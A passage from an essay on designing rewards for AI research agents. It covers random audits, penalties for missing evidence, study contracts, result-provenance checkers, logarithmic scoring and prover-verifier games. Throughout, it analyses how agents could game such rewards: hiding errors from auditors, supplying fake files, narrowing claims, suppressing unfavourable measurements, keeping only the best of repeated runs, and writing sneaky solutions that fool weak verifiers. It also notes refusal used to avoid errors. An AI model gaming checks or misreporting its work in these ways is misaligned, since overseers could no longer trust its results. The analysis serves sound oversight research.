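Auditors can find B's hidden errors only if they get what B withheld from everyone else. Suppose they receive A's data and code but nothing from B, and find 80% of A's errors but only 10% of B's. B's expected loss from audits falls to 0.0015*F*, less than A's 0.004*F*, so raising the penalty widens B's lead. No penalty can put A ahead of B unless auditors find more than about 27% of B's errors.

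Auditors also need an independent idea of what a correct answer looks like. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), removing one important rule from an automated checker changed about 10% of its decisions, and an auditor without the true rules couldn't have noticed. An AI auditor built on the same model as the research agent might share the agent's blind spots and miss its errors too.

An auditor also needs a reason to look hard. Agarwal and colleagues model an auditor that gains reward for each problem it finds and loses some for each check. If it gains 1 per problem and loses 0.1 per check, with no penalty for false alarms, checking is worthwhile only while more than 10% of answers are bad. So in equilibrium the audited system misbehaves 10% of the time, however large its penalty, and raising the penalty only makes the auditor check less often. The equilibrium isn't stable, and Agarwal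 and colleagues recommend adjusting both sides' rewards during training.

Their test paired a model that writes programs with one that looks for bugs. With adjusted rewards, wrong answers fell from 62% to 29% of all attempts, while two sets of fixed rewards left them at about 60%. The test used one training run per method. On new problems, the model trained with adjusted rewards declined to answer more often and solved fewer overall than one trained with a simple fixed reward, much like the models that learned to avoid false claims by refusing.

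If a developer selects 5% of papers by lottery, auditors no longer decide whether to check a paper, but they still decide how carefully to check it. Planted errors would help here as well, because they give auditors something to find even when the agent's work is good, and they show which auditors aren't looking.

### What paid error-hunting has found

The University of Bern's *ERROR* programme pays reviewers to look for errors in influential papers, and pays more for more serious errors. Reviewers earn a base fee of 250 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a bonus of up to 2,500. When its head, Malte Elson, described the programme in *The ERROR project*, it had published four reviews. One had found an error that affected a core conclusion of the paper.

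At the top rate, a review costs 3,500 francs, or about $4,200. Auditing 5% of papers at that price would add $210 per paper, about a fifth of the $1,120 it cost to produce a FARS paper. Finding reviewers is harder than paying them. ERROR planned 100 reviews in four years but has completed nine, with eight more under way, and many of the people it approaches decline or stop replying. At that pace, human audits could help compare finished agents but, like slow flags, couldn't supply enough verdicts for training.

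ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree, partly because data and code often aren't available otherwise, so many highly cited papers go unchecked. The reviewed papers aren't a random sample, and if authors with well-kept data are more willing to agree, these papers are better than average. Four reviews are also too few to tell us much about the error rate. A developer can review an AI agent's work without needing its agreement.

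A commenter on *The ERROR project* wondered whether its bounties might lead authors to plant mistakes for friends to find and then share the money. One of the programme's leaders replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose reviewers, and that they would have to wait years for a paper to become influential, which makes the scheme a poor one. That delay wouldn't protect a developer who trained a research agent and an auditor together and rewarded the auditor for each error it found.

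Paying for each error found also attracts reports that somebody has to check. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books because readers using language models were sending them faster than he could check them. AI reviewers can produce just as many. The one that found the most planted errors in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody knows how many were right.

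AI audits are getting cheaper. According to Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, the price of the cheapest system that finds half the errors in their benchmark fell about 90-fold in a year. They also found that the systems' confidence scores were too unreliable for deciding when a human could safely skip the review.

### Treating missing evidence as a bad sign

A developer can discourage hiding errors, instead of searching for them, by assuming the worst about any paper that arrives without its evidence. The underlying idea is often called the unravelling argument. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, for sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it.

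In a simple example, papers come in five equally common kinds, with a 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% or 50% chance of being right. Each author knows which kind their paper is and can prove it by releasing the data. Readers give every paper without data the average score of all such papers.

1. If nobody releases data, every paper scores 70. The authors of the 90% papers release theirs and score 90.
2. The remaining papers now average 65. The authors of the 80% papers release their data, and the average falls to 60.
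3. The authors of the 70% papers were content with the original average, but they now do better by releasing their data. The average falls to 55.
4. The authors of the 60% papers release their data as well, so only the 50% papers are left. Readers know exactly what silence means.

Disclosure is voluntary, and readers only have to work out which authors would choose not to disclose, without being especially suspicious of any of them.

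Each step depends on conditions that research may not meet. Authors must know how good their work is, and readers must know that the authors have the data. If some authors can't release their data, because of patient privacy for example, good papers stay in the silent group and keep its average from falling to the level of the worst papers. Releasing the data must also take little effort. If the effort of preparing it offsets 6 points of reward, authors with a 60% paper would end up with 54 by releasing the data, so they stay silent and get 55. The process then stops, and readers still can't tell the two worst kinds of paper apart.

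Readers must also be able to tell real evidence from false. A supplied file doesn't prove that the work is sound, as the false data in *Anaesthesia*'s spreadsheets showed. A reward that checks only whether files exist would teach an agent to supply them whether or not the work is sound.

Finally, readers must be sceptical enough, and authors must expect them to be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game where a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver or stay silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but disclosure remained incomplete. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour fairly accurately, and those who expected trusting receivers withheld more. According to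 the paper's 2015 version, senders also disclosed less often than the theory predicts.

Under a survival reward, readers rarely get the feedback that might make them more sceptical. They would learn to distrust papers without data by seeing those papers turn out to be wrong, but withholding the data prevents that. A laboratory that picks research agents by reading their records could go on for years trusting agents because nobody has refuted their papers.

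An automated reward needn't share this weakness. An article on VoxEU about disclosure by businesses suggests that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence", but a developer can write the right interpretation of silence into the scoring rule. Some claim checkers already do this for single statements by failing any claim for which they find no support. The rule only has to make the penalty for withholding data larger than the benefit. It doesn't depend on whether researchers who withhold data make more errors at present, which the psychology studies leave in doubt.

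### Comparing the three designs

| Design | What the developer must know | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide flags by *d* | The detection rate for each kind of paper | Regular planted errors, and over a thousand papers for a precise estimate of a system like B | If the developer overestimates *d*, hard-to-check work looks accurate |
| Random audits | How many errors auditors find, and a penalty large enough to matter | Expert time, and noise in training when audits are rare | If auditors can't see what the agent hid, a larger penalty rewards hiding more |
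| Assume the worst about missing evidence | What evidence a paper should have | Time to prepare files, and lost reward for sound work that can't share them | Agents supply false or useless files that nobody checks |

Experiments on AI training have tested audits most directly, though on chat answers and short programs rather than research papers. Experiments have tested division only where the developer set the audit probability, not where readers decided what to check.

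The last two designs work better together. Suppose an auditor records a failed audit whenever B doesn't provide the files requested. If B withholds them, it loses *F* on every audited paper, or 0.05*F* on average, and A overtakes B once *F* exceeds about 0.65. B therefore has a reason to share its files, which cuts its average loss to 0.012*F*. The developer still needs a penalty above 3.75 to keep A ahead once B shares them, but B can no longer avoid the penalty by withholding them.

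## Can AI systems be rewarded for making their work checkable?

Before a developer can penalise missing evidence, somebody has to decide what evidence a study should supply. If the agent decides, it can leave out whatever might expose a mistake and still submit a paper that looks complete. Waks and Glocker propose deciding this before the work begins, and a small test of theirs gives some support for doing so.

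### Requirements fixed in advance

Waks and Glocker put together records of eight machine learning studies and made a faulty copy of each. They then showed the records one at a time to 18 AI models, without the study's approved plan or the other version of the record. Six of the faults were contradictions within the record. In one, the methods being compared had received unequal training budgets. In another, a claim about new settings rested entirely on internal data. Between 16 and 18 models flagged each of these. The other two faults were omissions. Two models flagged a record with no description of how the data was divided, and one model flagged a record without a required results file.

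A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two parts of a paper, but can notice a gap only by knowing what the paper should contain. Suppose two papers are identical, and neither reports a test on a second dataset. If only one study's plan required that test, only that study's paper is defective, and a reader can't tell which one it is from the papers alone.

A study contract is a plan that a person approves before the agent runs anything. It sets the question, the data, the methods to compare, the measures, the list of runs, the evidence each claim needs and how broad the claims may be. It also specifies which changes the agent may make as results come in. The agent can read the contract and propose amendments, but only a person can approve them. Afterwards, a program compares the contract with a log of what ran. This check is only reliable if the agent cannot edit the log.

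If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the study has to account for all 24. A retry of a failed run counts as another attempt at that run, not as an extra success. A log of every attempt would have exposed the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test.

Waks and Glocker's checking program found all eight faults and raised no false alarms, but it had large advantages over the AI models, which didn't have the approved plans or the rule written for each fault. The models were also instructed to abstain if a record didn't contain enough information, which is sensible. They abstained in 32 of the 144 faulty cases, gave no usable answer in eight and never declared a faulty record sound. They also abstained in 63 of the 144 sound cases. The test used only eight pairs, all devised by Waks and Glocker. They propose a fairer test that gives the program and the models the same information, but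 haven't run it.

They haven't trained an agent under contracts either, and they point out that an agent rewarded for claims that meet their contracts could game them by proposing narrow studies with trivial requirements. This is claim minimisation again, but at the planning stage. To prevent it, the developer would have to set a substantial task, record every study that the agent narrows or abandons, and measure usefulness separately from compliance.

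### Requirements met only on paper

Many journals already require every paper to say whether its data are available. For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak examined the articles that 333 BioMed Central journals had published in January 2019 and wrote to the authors who had said they would share their data. According to figures quoted in metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable?*, 254 of 1,792 sets of authors replied, and 123 (6.8%) provided the data.

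Some of those who didn't send data may have changed jobs, lost the files, or ignored an email from a stranger. Still, rewarding the statement would have meant giving 1,792 rewards when data arrived only 123 times.

Language models are of limited help in checking the statements. The machine learning conference NeurIPS asks authors to answer 15 questions, such as whether a paper gives access to its data and code, and to justify each answer in a sentence or two. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) built an assistant on GPT-4 that compared each answer with the paper and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Authors volunteered 234 submissions. Over 70% of those who answered a later survey found the assistant useful, and 35 described specific changes they would make.

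These authors had no reason to fool the assistant, because nobody else saw its feedback. When Goldberg and colleagues posed as a dishonest author and had an AI system rewrite the justifications, the assistant became significantly more lenient, and invented justifications could raise the scores. The assistant also ignored anything behind a link, so it couldn't check whether linked code existed. In 40 cases authors submitted a paper twice, and their justifications tended to be much longer the second time. That may have been honest improvement, but an agent in training could learn that longer justifications score better and improve nothing else.

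Rewarding the evidence would be safer than rewarding a description of it. The agent might have to supply a script that produces the number in the paper. But a script can print the right number without computing it, so a checker has to trace the number back to the experiment.

### When a strict check fails sound work

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a checker that does this. They hand-labelled 211 results reported in the AI-written papers that the Carnegie Mellon team had assessed. Of these, 158 came from the experiment that the paper described, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only six had no source in the files. In one mismatch, a paper reported as its method's error a number that was really the standard deviation from a different run.

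Searching the files for the reported number is nearly useless, since this accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported results. The new checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the file. It then tries false values close to the reported one, such as ten values between 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583, and certifies the result only if the reported value fits its context better than all of them. It certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those (92%) came from the right experiment.

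However, 80 of the 126 results the checker didn't certify were also traceable. A developer who treated "not certified" as "false" would penalise 80 sound results to catch 46 unsound ones. After adjusting for how they picked the results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in the other were traceable. The checker often missed sound results for trivial reasons, such as a sentence that reported several numbers or a vague label in a file.

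A language model that saw the same evidence as the human labellers made the opposite mistake. It recognised 95% of the traceable results but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using both and sending doubtful cases to a person.

A reward could do this by adding points for certified results, subtracting points for results that somebody shows to be wrong, and giving zero for the rest. An agent with a wrong result would still score higher if nobody checked it, but one with a sound result would score highest by having it checked. An honest agent could therefore raise its score by labelling its files clearly, which would also help human readers. However, certification only establishes where a number came from, so a badly designed experiment could still produce certified results.

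Adding more checks also hurts honest agents. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions an AI system's claim piece by piece and rejects it as soon as one check fails. Each added check may catch a false claim, but it may also fail a true one by mistake. Suppose a false claim passes each check 80% of the time and a true one 98% of the time, independently. Then 11% of false claims and 82% of true ones pass ten checks, while 1% of false claims and 67% of true ones pass 20. If the checker's total effort is fixed, adding checks also means doing each one less carefully, so true claims would probably pass each check less than 98% of the time.

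### Paying for specific claims

An agent could pass all these checks with claims that rule out almost nothing. To prevent this, a developer can give larger rewards to claims that rule out more or, in Popper's terms, have more content. When the claim concerns a number, a scoring rule can set the reward without anyone judging how vague a sentence is.

Suppose an agent is estimating a quantity that must lie between 0 and 10. It has good reason to think the quantity lies between 2 and 3, and in cases like this it is right nine times out of ten. Under a survival reward, the agent does best by writing "between 0 and 10", because nobody can flag that as wrong. If it writes "between 2 and 3", it loses the reward whenever it is wrong and someone notices.

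Under the logarithmic score, the agent instead spreads its probability over the whole range. The score is the natural logarithm of the density, meaning the probability per unit of the range, that it gave to the true value. A uniform forecast has a density of 0.1 everywhere, so it scores ln 0.1, or −2.30, whatever happens. A narrow forecast might put 90% on the interval from 2 to 3 and spread the other 10% over the remaining nine units. Its density is 0.9 inside the interval and about 0.011 outside, which gives scores of −0.105 and −4.50. If it is right 90% of the time, it averages

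0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−4.50) = −0.54

This is much better than −2.30, so the agent gains by saying what it knows.

An agent gets the best average score by stating its true confidence. The narrow forecast beats the uniform one only if the value falls between 2 and 3 more than half the time. An agent that is right 60% of the time averages −1.86 if it claims 90% confidence and −1.55 if it claims 60%. A reward for the number of claims doesn't favor stating true confidence, and models responded to one such reward by adding true statements of little relevance.

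### Outcomes that never arrive

Nobody can compute the score until someone learns the true value, which may never happen for many research findings. The developer then has to decide what an unmeasured claim earns, and a careless choice brings back the original problem. If unmeasured claims earned 0, which seems neutral, an agent would do best by making claims that nobody will ever measure, because both forecasts in the example average less than 0.

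The developer could instead give unmeasured claims the uniform forecast's −2.30. An agent that can forecast better than that would then benefit from being measured. But suppose the agent can also suppress any measurement outside the interval from 2 to 3. Each failure then counts as unmeasured and scores −2.30 instead of −4.50, which raises the average for its narrow forecast from −0.54 to −0.33. Somebody other than the agent therefore has to choose which claims to measure, and the agent mustn't be able to withdraw a claim after seeing the result.

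A developer can reward accurate forecasts by checking only some of them. For example, an agent that reports an effect of vitamin D on depression could also forecast what an independent repeat of the trial would find. If the developer repeats a random 5% of such studies and scores only those forecasts, honest and specific forecasts still earn the best average score, though the scores are noisier. This would work best for computer experiments, which are easy to repeat.

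An agent could also get excellent scores by forecasting well-known facts, such as the boiling point of water, so the developer should compare each forecast with what informed people already believed. And many valuable claims don't reduce to a number that somebody will measure. There may be no single test for an explanation of why a method works, and no test at all for a useful new concept.

### Falsifiable guesses

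*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2011) proves that requiring every claim to rule something out, and fining the agent if that thing happens, doesn't keep out experts who know nothing. In the paper's model, Alice pays Bob a fee for a theory that declares some event impossible, and fines him if the event occurs. She wants Bob to accept the deal only if he knows something about the data.

In a 2008 working paper with the same title, Olszewski and Sandroni begin with an urn. Say the balls may have any of ten colours, and Bob must declare one colour impossible before Alice draws a ball. If he has never seen inside the urn, he can pick a colour at random, which gives him a one-in-ten chance of ruling out the colour Alice draws, whatever the urn contains. If Alice pays him a fee of 1 and fines him 8 when he is wrong, he expects to make 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A fine of 11 would deter him from guessing,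 but if the ten colours are equally common, it would also deter an honest expert who has looked inside, because any colour the expert rules out has the same one-in-ten chance of being drawn.

More data don't solve the problem. Suppose Bob has to make claims about an endless series of coin tosses. He might say that one particular sequence of heads and tails won't come up in the first 10 tosses, that another won't come up in the next 11, another in the next 12, and so on. If he picks each sequence at random, the chance that any of them ever comes up is at most

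1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + … = 1/512

Bob's theory makes infinitely many testable claims, but he will almost certainly never pay the fine. If Alice raises the fine above 512 times the fee, Bob can start with longer sequences.

Most of the assumptions favour Alice. She can test the theory forever and set any fine she likes, and Bob judges every plan by the worst data that could turn up. The result is stronger because he wins anyway. But the model also gives Bob considerable freedom. He can pick his theory at random without Alice knowing, he gets the same fee however little the theory rules out, and he pays the fine only if something he called impossible happens. An AI agent that chose its own claims would have the same freedom if the developer required only that they be falsifiable.

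The logarithmic score takes much of it away. If Bob gives a colour no probability and Alice draws it, his score is minus infinity. He can still take part, but if he knows nothing about the urn, the best score he can guarantee is again −2.30, which he gets by making the vaguest forecast, with equal probability for all ten colours.

Olszewski and Sandroni also describe a contract that does keep guessers out. Alice observes one swan after another. Any theory implies a point after which the first non-white swan is very unlikely to appear. Bob receives a small fee and pays a fine if the first non-white swan appears after the point his theory implies. An informed expert expects to profit. A guesser can't rule out that the first non-white swan will appear so late that it refutes almost any theory he might have picked, so he declines if he fears the worst. An agent in training responds to average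 reward instead, so it might hardly react to a fine that depends on such an unusual series of events. The discouraging result doesn't depend on Bob's pessimism, because there his random guessing pays on average whatever the data.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) reply that falsifiability can identify worthless theories if the informed expert can acquire more information. In the urn example, an expert who could find a colour with less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing would accept a fine that deters a guesser. A developer might therefore give an agent time and money for further experiments before it commits to a claim, and set a larger penalty.

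### Training for a weaker checker

A specific claim can still come with an argument that nobody can follow. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model (the prover) has to convince a weaker one (the verifier), which stands in for a human reader with limited time. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school maths problems, using two-stage rounds, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

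1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover received instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did.

The next verifier trained on the new solutions as well, including the sneaky ones. Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and the sneaky solutions became subtler.

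For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. After the prover–verifier game, the model solved many more problems than at the start, and people could judge its helpful solutions about as well as those from before training.

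*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of the model trained to make its work checkable at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. This is close to rewarding research for surviving scrutiny, except that the scrutiny is quick. They let each round continue until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. The prover generally took longer to fool the verifier in later rounds, but in a pilot study people didn't get significantly better at judging the solutions. The main version of the game avoided this by also rewarding correctness, so it needs problems with known answers. A developer could train on such problems and hope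 that the clear style carries over to open research, but Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of maths problems and didn't test whether it does.

The verifier also had to be the right size. The game worked with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range, training became unstable. With one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow.

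Kim and Lee address the tax by training separate models to solve and explain. One model, the solver, learns only to get the right answer. A second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer. The translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer unusually convincing. On their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with the ordinary game.

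The gap of more than 30 points probably exaggerates the tax. The ordinary prover had to write a checkable solution without working privately first, and Kim and Lee suggest that this may have caused much of the loss. Their experiment, which used small, older models, shows that a second model can rewrite solutions without losing accuracy. They describe the rewritten solutions as shorter and better structured, but no people judged them, so whether people find them easier to check hasn't yet been tested.

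With a research agent, the same division would let one model concentrate on the research while another wrote it up for a sceptical reader. The translator can spell out a skipped step, but it can't supply an experiment that the solver never ran. It could also keep the solver's answer and still mislead readers about how the solver got there. If the solver ran an experiment ten times and kept the best result, the translator could write a clear paper about that result without mentioning the other nine. To report the work honestly, the translator would need the full log and a reward for reporting what the log contains.

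### Honest work that is hard to check

Any reward for checkability also penalises good work that is hard to check. An agent that studies patient records can't publish them, a theorist may have no experiment to repeat, and in a new field nobody has agreed on what evidence a study should include. If an agent can choose its own topics, it will move towards public datasets and standard tests.

One problem is that easy checks aren't always informative. You et al. measure the real effort of checking a claim by dividing the effort the check takes by the decisiveness of the evidence, rated from 0 to 1. A proof that takes 100 hours to read and settles the question (a decisiveness of 1) scores 100. A simulation that takes ten hours to repeat but settles little (a decisiveness of 0.05) scores 200. A developer who rewarded agents for work that checkers could get through quickly would favour the simulation.

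When data are private, the developer can ask the agent to share them with an auditor in confidence instead of publishing them, and count the evidence as supplied if the agent does so. *Anaesthesia*'s editors, for example, could inspect patients' measurements that most readers never saw. Fewer people will look at private data than at open data, so *d* will usually be lower, and any correction for unequal scrutiny has to allow for that.

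Some theoretical work can be checked with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Zhang and colleagues include proof assistants among the exact checkers a reviewer can rely on, but note that the formal theorem may not match the original informal claim. A person still has to compare the two. There may be no good check for a new concept or a broad explanation, and a developer who insists on one will get less ambitious ideas.

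In a new field, a strict plan can stop an agent from following up a surprising finding. Waks and Glocker's contracts let an agent depart from the approved plan, but unless a person approves an amendment, the result counts as exploratory and supports only a weaker claim. The reward for exploratory work would have to be lower than for a confirmed result but still well above zero, or agents would stop exploring.

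A developer can also assign the questions and compare only attempts at the same question. The agent then gains nothing by seeking out neglected topics or by abandoning private data for public data. Someone still has to decide how much research to devote to questions that are hard to check, and has to judge their importance without using the reward as a guide.
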